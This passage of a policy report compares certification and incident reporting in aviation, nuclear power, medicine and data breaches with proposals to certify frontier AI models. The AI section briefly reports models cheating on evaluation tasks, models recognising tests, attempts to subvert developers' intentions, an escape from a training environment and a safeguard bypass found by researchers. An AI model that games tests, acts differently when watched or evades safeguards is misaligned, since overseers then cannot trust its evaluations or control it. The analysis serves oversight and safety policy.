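The act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, a rule lawmakers wrote because of the MAX. Two new versions of the MAX were still waiting for approval when that date arrived. The rule threatened to delay them, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

Boeing lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. After eight months the agency found that production quality was about the same whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates, and Boeing took over all of them on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The agency still inspects Boeing's factories, and in May 2025 it renewed for three years the company's wider authority to act on its behalf.

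Boeing's inspectors knew that their results would help decide whether they got the job back, so the alternating weeks only resembled an experiment. Better inspection of finished aircraft also would not have caught the fault in MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

The MAX shows how certification can fail, but it is of little use in estimating how many crashes certification has prevented. Every airliner needs a certificate, so there are no uncertified ones to compare. Small aircraft allow a rough comparison, because Americans may build and fly their own without a type certificate. A 2012 study by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, found that home-built aircraft made up about 10 per cent of the private fleet but had 21 per cent of its fatal accidents in 2011. This correlation doesn't establish that certification prevents accidents, because people who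 fly home-built aircraft may also take more risks in the air.

### Six years for a reactor design

Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been able to certify a reactor design before anyone chooses a site for it. Its staff review the design, the public can comment on it, and the commission writes the approved design into its regulations. A power company still needs a licence to build and run the reactor, but the hearings for that licence do not normally reopen questions that the certification settled.

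NuScale, an American company, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in December 2016 to certify the design of a small 50-megawatt reactor. The commission finished its technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application.

The commission left three questions for whoever wanted to build the reactor, including whether the thin tubes that carry steam could withstand an unsteady flow of water. By then NuScale had decided that it could sell the reactor more easily at 77 megawatts, which required another approval. The commission granted it in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. The second review was much faster partly because the staff already knew the design. Nobody has built the original version, which took six years to certify. Before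 the second approval, NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities based in Utah, had cancelled their project because of rising costs.

The safety benefit of reactor design certification is unknown. Most American reactors are older than the process, and the only ones built to a certified design are two large reactors in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024.

Nuclear licensing in general has a longer record. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, that rules out a yearly meltdown risk above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is 1 in 10,000, so the record is still too short to confirm that reactors meet it.

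### Approving a medicine

American drug companies have had to give the FDA evidence of safety since 1938, but at first they could start selling a new drug if the agency did not object in time. A 1962 law made them wait for approval and prove in controlled trials that the drug worked.

Congress tightened the rules for drug approval after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The drug never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. She acted under the 1938 law, so the most famous success of drug approval did not depend on the stricter rules that followed. The company seeking approval had still given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and a few babies in the United States suffered the same injuries.

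A company usually tests a drug first on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients and finally on up to several thousand. In the best trials, researchers choose at random who gets the drug.

Clinical trials are much better at showing that a drug works than at finding rare dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is only a 26 per cent chance that at least one case will occur in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people.

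The clearest benefit of the 1962 law came when expert panels and the FDA reviewed the drugs that companies had introduced since 1938. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective for their stated uses. So doctors and patients had been buying many drugs without good evidence that they worked.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law did more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from over 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman calculated from the size of the drug market that, without the law, the number would have stayed close to its old level. He also found little sign that new drugs had become more effective. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines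 would.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. Peltzman also relied partly on what doctors kept prescribing to judge whether drugs worked. Doctors find it hard to tell from their own patients whether a drug works, because many patients get better without treatment, and the FDA's review suggests that doctors had often been wrong.

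In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the American law, the law roughly halved the productivity of research. The true effect may have been larger, because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964. Most of the evidence thus supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced the number of new drugs. His claim that patients lost overall is much less certain, because it depends on how good the missing drugs would have been.

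### Too slow or too fast

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times.

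FDA staff then found errors in the data, and the researchers published a correction the same year with smaller, less certain estimates. Carpenter and his co-authors thought the pattern survived, but the FDA staff disagreed. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs from the following decade and found about 1.9 times as many safety problems among those approved close to a deadline. This supports the original finding but does not show that deadlines caused the problems, because reviewers may take until the deadline over drugs that were doubtful from the start.

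Faster drug reviews also save lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that they had given patients between 140,000 and 310,000 extra years of life. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, that harm would come to about 56,000 lost years of life.

The right amount of caution in approving a drug depends on the disease. With the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, and researchers often plan the trial so that a good drug has an 80 per cent chance. If the FDA loosened the threshold so that 20 per cent of useless drugs passed, about 97.5 per cent of good ones would pass the same trial. Out of 100 useless and 100 good drugs, 17.5 more of each would then reach patients on average. The looser threshold would be better for diseases where a good drug would do more good than a useless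 one would do harm.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a fuller version of this calculation in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, far looser than the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, slightly stricter than the standard. These figures depend on how the paper weighs the harm from each kind of mistake, but they show that a single threshold can be too cautious for some patients and not cautious enough for others.

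### Devices approved first in Europe

European governments have long left the approval of medical devices such as heart valves and artificial hips to private organisations. Manufacturers choose and pay these organisations, which compete for their business. In the United States the FDA approves the riskiest devices itself.

Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared device approval in Europe and the United States using 309 new devices for the heart, joints and nervous system. Of the 232 that Europe approved first, 27 per cent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 per cent of the 77 that the United States approved first. After they adjusted for differences between the devices and for time on the market, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.2.

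This fits the evidence from Gujarat's factory auditors and New York's garages, where competition for clients made inspectors lenient. But Europe also required less evidence from manufacturers, who had to show only that a device was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also wanted evidence that high-risk devices helped patients. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the weaker standard from the effect of competition among those applying it.

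Companies may also have taken their most experimental devices to Europe first. When the study ended, 103 of the 232 had no American approval, perhaps because the FDA would have rejected some of them. European patients got the successful devices earlier, a benefit that a count of recalls leaves out. The European Union has since tightened its supervision of the private organisations.

### What certifiers could rely on

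Certification in all these industries depended on conditions that took decades to build up.

| Condition | Airliners | Reactors | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable design** | One design stays in production for decades | The certified design is fixed unless the commission approves a change | The active ingredient stays the same after approval |
| **Known failure modes** | Investigators have explained most past crashes | Engineers have studied the ways a core can melt since the 1970s | Doctors know which organs drugs tend to damage |
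| **Agreed tests** | Flight tests and failure calculations | Scale models and computer simulations | Randomised trials |
| **Able regulator** | Engineers and test pilots | Nuclear engineers | Doctors and statisticians |

A test result is useful only while the product remains as the regulator tested it. NuScale needed a second approval because it changed its reactor's output. Boeing changed the 737 so many times over half a century that approving each change no longer amounted to approving the whole aircraft.

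Regulators learned about most failure modes from accidents, often fatal ones. Even with that knowledge, familiar parts can fail in unfamiliar combinations. Engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX knew that a sensor could break, but they had not worked out what pilots would do when a broken sensor triggered software the pilots had never heard of.

Agreed tests make it harder for a regulator to favour one company over another. Drug trials are the strongest of these tests because they directly measure what happens to patients. A calculated rate of one failure in a billion hours is weaker evidence because nobody can check it before the aircraft enters service.

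Even a good certification test is useful only if the regulator understands the results. The FAA employed capable engineers, but it did not analyze the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, in detail until January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft.

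## Whether a frontier AI model can be certified

Certifiers of aircraft, reactors and medicines mostly understand the faults they test for, and the products mostly stay the same, but frontier AI models change often and can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Whether certification could still work depends partly on what the certificate covers: a model, the company that makes it, or an argument that the model is safe for a particular use.

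### What a certificate could cover

To certify a model, an assessor would test what one fixed version can do, such as finding flaws in software, and how well its safeguards hold. But people use a model through other software, which gives it instructions, connects it to tools and filters out dangerous requests. Lacsina reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that when Anthropic got the June export controls on Fable 5 lifted, it had added a new filter but left the model itself largely unchanged. A certificate for the model alone would not have reflected the new filter.

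The British Standards Institution (BSI), which sells certification, tests finished applications such as a company's chatbot, including the company's own data and filters. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* lists what these tests can measure, including whether answers are correct, relevant and free of abuse. The results help a buyer choose a chatbot, but they are of little use in judging whether an agent could break into a stranger's computers.

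To certify an organisation, an assessor reads its procedures, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether staff follow the procedures. BSI already certifies organisations this way under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the standard as an influence on its approach. One certificate could cover many models, which suits an industry that releases them quickly.

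However, a company with good procedures can still have bad habits. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and argued in October that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He did not think new rules alone would fix this, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. An assessor would have to find out whether managers delay a launch when staff raise doubts, which is harder to check than a written policy.

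A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and an assessor checks it for weak steps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't use its model to attack hospitals. It argues that a filter stops 99 per cent of such requests and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the rest, so only one request in 2,000 gets through. The assessor would ask whether requests disguised to get past the filter could also get past the monitor, because then the true figure could be close to one in 100. The assessor would also ask how often a criminal can try. Even at one in 2,000, a criminal who makes 2,000 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer bans him first.

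### Scores that depend on how the assessor tests

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The score was 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but a test of hacking could have the same problem. Suppose the law required strict safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent. Of these two results, one would exempt the model and the other would put it well above the threshold. The assessor could apply the safeguards at a lower score, but would have to choose a margin of more than 17 points before seeing the better result. A margin that wide would also impose costly safeguards on some harmless models.

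Testing with several kinds of software, as the foundation did, is a better answer, though a criminal may later build something that no assessor tried. Bengio and colleagues report that models do much better on complex problems when they can use more computing power before answering, so an assessor with a small budget may also underestimate them.

A result can also change depending on how evaluators score cheating. METR, the non-profit that helped review OpenAI's safeguards, estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June it produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the estimates robust.

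Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the assessor excludes those 20 tasks. An assessor can avoid disputes by choosing the rule in advance. A safety certificate should probably report the cheating separately, because an agent that cheats on a test may also exceed its instructions in real use.

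Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels on perplexity and other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

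OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check. An assessor could run every developer's model on the same secret text, but perplexity would still miss the gains from reasoning.

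Short tests can also miss unsafe behaviour, because a model may refuse a dangerous request at first and then comply as the user gradually changes the context. Anthropic made this point in a November paper that criticised tests that use a single question and count refusals, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Long conversations are closer to real use, but there are far too many possible ones to test them all.

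### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so developers could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. Suppose one model in ten would misbehave in real use. If a test catches 80 per cent of those and never fails a good model, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being bad. If the bad models often recognise the test, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, the chance is about 8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance before testing.

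OpenAI proposed in September that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits at which work has to stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Assessors can use this tracking to judge when not to trust a result, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

Evidence from ordinary work avoids part of the problem. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, will assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions, both in tests and during internal use. It will also examine whether training encouraged such attempts and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. The last question may matter most, because a clean record means little if a model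 can plan in ways that monitors miss.

### Changes after approval

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September, did worse in alignment tests than a predecessor less than a month old, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Approval for one version therefore can't safely cover the next, even if the version number changes only slightly.

The usual remedy is to require a new approval after defined changes, such as further training, new tools or weaker filters. The rule should compare each new version with the last one the regulator approved. Suppose a developer needs a new approval whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by 5 points. If the rule compares each update only with the one before, four 4-point updates would raise the score by 16 points without a review. Boeing's many separate changes to the 737 exposed a similar gap in aircraft certification.

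The return of Fable 5 was the closest the US government has come to re-approving a changed AI system. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government then lifted its controls. But the filter also stopped more harmless programming requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A regulator would have to judge how much usefulness to give up for each improvement in safety.

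Reviews also have to keep pace with releases. By late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra's release, thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a clear edge over its rivals. If five developers each released a leading model every three months, and each review took ten specialists two months, the 20 reviews a year would need about 33 full-time specialists. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $10 million, which is the whole budget of the American testing centre but very little for a government.

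The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. In this example, a two-month review would take up most of the time before the developer's next model was ready. Certifying the developer and reviewing only what had changed could shorten the review, but any mistake in the original review would carry over to later models.

### Danger before release

Certification required only for release would not have covered the Hugging Face breach or the September escape from OpenAI's offline training, so assessors would also have to inspect models during training. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

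In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

The process has five main steps, as described by the journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

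1. The training team writes a safety case that covers how it trains, contains and monitors the model.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.
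5. If someone finds a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

A regulator could ask for much the same, though everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted the company to count attempted misbehavior as an incident even if safeguards stopped it, and worried that a list of known risks would miss unknown ones.

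The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Its legal commitments are narrower. The governance framework it wrote in May for California and the European Union covers released models, but covers internal use only in some cases. A regulator enforcing the framework would therefore not cover some of the checks that OpenAI says it now makes.

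Safety cases have so far led OpenAI to adopt a new internal procedure and given some outsiders documents to examine. The outside assessments began too recently to show whether the arguments in the safety cases are sound.

### Evaluators inside the company

Assessors who work inside a company can see training records, unreleased models and failed experiments that would never appear in a final test. OpenAI's November agreements are the fullest trial of this approach yet, although each covers a small part of the company's work.

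| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
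| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fall well short of that promise, because evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality.

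Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their firing gives them a reason to be critical, but the published terms partly support their claim. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions.

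None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor would have to check this before certifying the company, so even good results from all four would not justify certification.

### What government testing has delivered

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a narrower bypass.

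Even if the testers were right that no universal method existed, they could have missed a narrow one, because users spend far more time with a model than testers do.

Anthropic later found that several less capable models could spot the same software flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one attack in the Amazon report. Anthropic has a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but a regulator should make the same comparison, because blocking one model does little good if criminals can get the same help from another.

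The Decoder also quoted Anthropic's view that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to such methods. If so, no model could meet a standard of perfect safeguards, and certifiers would have to set an acceptable level of failure. Anthropic says it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating bypasses.

The Fable 5 tests gave Anthropic a chance to fix weaknesses before launch, but they did not protect it from a shutdown, because passing them had no legal effect. The UK institute can test a model and advise its developer, but neither it nor the American centre issues certificates.

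*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A week earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed what remained unclear, including how reviews would work, which models would count as frontier and whether developers could really decline. The administration had not published the framework by October, so outsiders still could not answer those questions.

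The American testing centre is also in a weak position to judge AI developers. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring it money and influence. The centre no longer publishes its safety reports, so the public cannot tell which group is right.

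### When a weak certificate is worse than none

A certificate can lead people to trust a system more than the evidence justifies. BSI cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside body had validated them. BSI sells such validation, but the survey still suggests that certificates affect what buyers do. A buyer may, for example, take a certificate for accurate answers as proof that an agent will stay within its instructions.

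Suppose a company keeps an uncertified agent away from its most important systems. The agent has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a serious failure that would cost $50 million, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. Weak certification reduces the chance to 1.5 per cent, but the company then gives the agent wider access, so a failure would cost $200 million. The expected loss rises to $3 million a year. In this example, certification reduces the expected loss only if it brings the yearly chance of failure below 0.5 per cent.

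Wider access also brings benefits, and a company that understands the risk may reasonably accept it. The certificate does harm when it leads the company to underestimate the risk, or when a regulator relies on it and stops checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI systems on faith in institutions instead of evidence they can verify. A certificate that gave only a pass mark would require that kind of faith.

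An assessor can reduce the danger by stating which version of the model and which software it tested, for what use, and which questions it could not answer. Apollo plans to report the limits of its work at OpenAI in this way. The certificate should also expire quickly and lapse after a serious incident. If the evidence is too weak even for a limited certificate, an assessor can still report its findings to a regulator without awarding a pass that buyers might misread.

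On present evidence, an assessor could reasonably certify a customer service system that does one well-tested job and has no access to outside networks. Current tests fall far short of supporting a certificate that a frontier model is safe for any use. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which will have to decide how narrow its standards should be.

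## Whether incident reporting has reduced accidents in other industries

If tests can't reveal every danger in advance, people have to learn from failures. Airlines, hospitals and carmakers have collected reports of failures for years, with very different results.

A report prevents an accident only if five things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. They tell a person or body that can use the information.
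3. An analyst works out the cause and sees that it could happen again.
4. Someone with the authority to fix it does so.
5. Someone checks that the fix is in place and works.

Suppose each of the five steps from a failure to a lasting fix succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the previous one has. About 33 per cent of failures (0.8⁵) then lead to a lasting fix, and perfect reporting would raise this to 41 per cent. But if analysts have time to understand only 5 per cent of the reports, the share falls to about 2 per cent, and perfect reporting would raise it to less than 3. A law that produces more reports therefore achieves little if analysts don't have time to understand most of them.

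### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

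The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots who used it had to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, with money from the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report voluntarily to NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

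According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within 10 days, provided it has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence do not qualify.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the FAA will notice and suspend them for 60 days. If the pilot says nothing, the expected suspension is six days. Confessing to the FAA could bring the full 60. Reporting to NASA doesn't add to the risk, because NASA keeps the pilot's name confidential, and if the FAA notices anyway, the pilot can show the receipt for the report to avoid the suspension.

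Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for details, and they later remove all identifying information and destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can deal with it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X on its pavement after an alert, although the area already met the official standard.

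NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't make anyone act on the alerts, and it doesn't verify the reports. The reports probably overrepresent mistakes that could lead to a pilot losing their licence, since pilots gain the most from reporting those.

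### Accident investigation and the Washington collision

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents, and the board investigates every one. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can find the FAA at fault.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that traffic data since 2018 contained 348 encounters in which helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. On one of those routes, a helicopter flying along the riverbank at the maximum recommended height would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching one of the runways.

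People had also reported the danger. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, a working group recommended moving or removing that route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA also had no records showing that it had done the yearly route reviews its own rules required.

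Detection and reporting therefore worked, but analysis and the fix failed. The Army failed earlier, at detection. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) explains that the Army did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the permitted height.

The board issued an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts, which was much the same change the working group had requested before the deaths.

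### How much credit aviation reporting deserves

Nobody has measured how many accidents the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". Every American pilot could use the system from the start, so there is no comparison group.

The long-run trend suggests that incident reporting did not dramatically reduce airline accidents. In Nancy Rose's comparison, accident rates after 1978 stayed close to their downward trend of 1955–77. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began only at the end of that period, so it did not noticeably speed up the improvement. It may still have helped the improvement continue once airlines had solved the easier problems. A useful effect could also be too small to see in the trend. If reporting increased the annual fall in the accident rate from 7 to 8 per cent, the rate after ten years would be only about 10 per cent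 lower than without reporting.

Comparing single years shows even less about whether incident reporting reduces accidents, because accidents and deaths can move in opposite directions. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 15 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but deaths among passengers and crew rose from 268 to 420. Counts of voluntary reports don't answer the question either. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers voluntary reports from business aviation, concluded that they show where risk is concentrated but can't yet measure how much it has changed.

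The better evidence comes from particular changes. NASA says ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the collision warning system that airliners now carry. But engines, simulators and radar improved in the same decades. Around the time of the TWA crash, the FAA also began to require an alarm for pilots flying too close to the ground, so even the decline in that kind of crash has at least two possible causes. Reports and investigations probably helped make flying safer, but no study can measure how much of the improvement they caused.

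### Hospitals that record more than they fix

Healthcare copied aviation's reporting systems, but with weaker results. The inspector general of the US health department examined the care of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. Investigators asked hospitals about 266 of these events. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49 per cent of those, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16 per cent, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

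Many of these events were missed because staff did not recognise the harm, whereas pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain. According to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. OR Manager (2025) reported that in another 20 per cent, staff could not tell the harm from the patient's illness.

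The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 patient harm events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 to outside authorities, but they reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Authorities learned of fewer than 2 per cent of the 266 events through compulsory reports. HHS OIG also found in *Adverse Events* that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements.

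Hospitals have become better at recording harm. In 2012 the inspector general found that they missed 86 per cent of events, according to TechTarget. Yet the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm hardly changed. It was 27 per cent in October 2008 and about a quarter ten years later, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Patients and treatments also changed over the decade, so this doesn't prove that reporting is useless, but it is what one would expect if hospitals recorded more harm and fixed little.

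Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, wrote that in healthcare "we collect too much and do too little." He argued that health services had spent 15 years building databases, forms and categories, and should now build the capacity to investigate. If a hospital group receives 20,000 reports a year and has five investigators who each complete one case a week, it can investigate about 250, or just over 1 per cent. Another 10,000 reports would lower that share unless the group also hired more investigators.

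A high volume of alerts can also make people less attentive. Homendy cited research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of automatic conflict alerts in air traffic control are a nuisance, which may make controllers respond poorly to the few that matter.

Macrae's critics defended incident reports more than the systems that collect them. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from researchers who had analysed over 50,000 reports from primary care in England and Wales, agreed that health services should not aim simply to collect more. The researchers thought that services could learn more by seeking reports from particular professions. But doctors may keep quiet because they fear punishment, as Stewart, Harrison and Lawton (2013) wrote in *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents*.

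### Data breaches and the people they affect

Data breach laws rely less on a central analyst. A company that loses personal data must tell the people affected, who can then protect themselves, for example by blocking new credit in their names. The cost and embarrassment of disclosure may also lead companies to guard data better.

American states passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using figures from the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), they found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 per cent between 2002 and 2009.

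The laws may have had a larger effect on the thefts they could prevent. Romanosky and his co-authors found that no more than 35 per cent of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches. If the laws affected only those thefts, the 6.1 per cent overall reduction means that they prevented at least 6.1/35, or about 17 per cent, of them.

The estimate is uncertain, though. A draft of the same paper, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the question as "far from settled". The estimate may also understate the benefit, because the commission's figures count complaints, and a warning letter may prompt people to check their accounts and complain.

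The laws also differ too much for an average to show which design works. Kesari notes in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that they vary in what companies must tell regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before the duty to notify applies.

### Crash reports from automated cars

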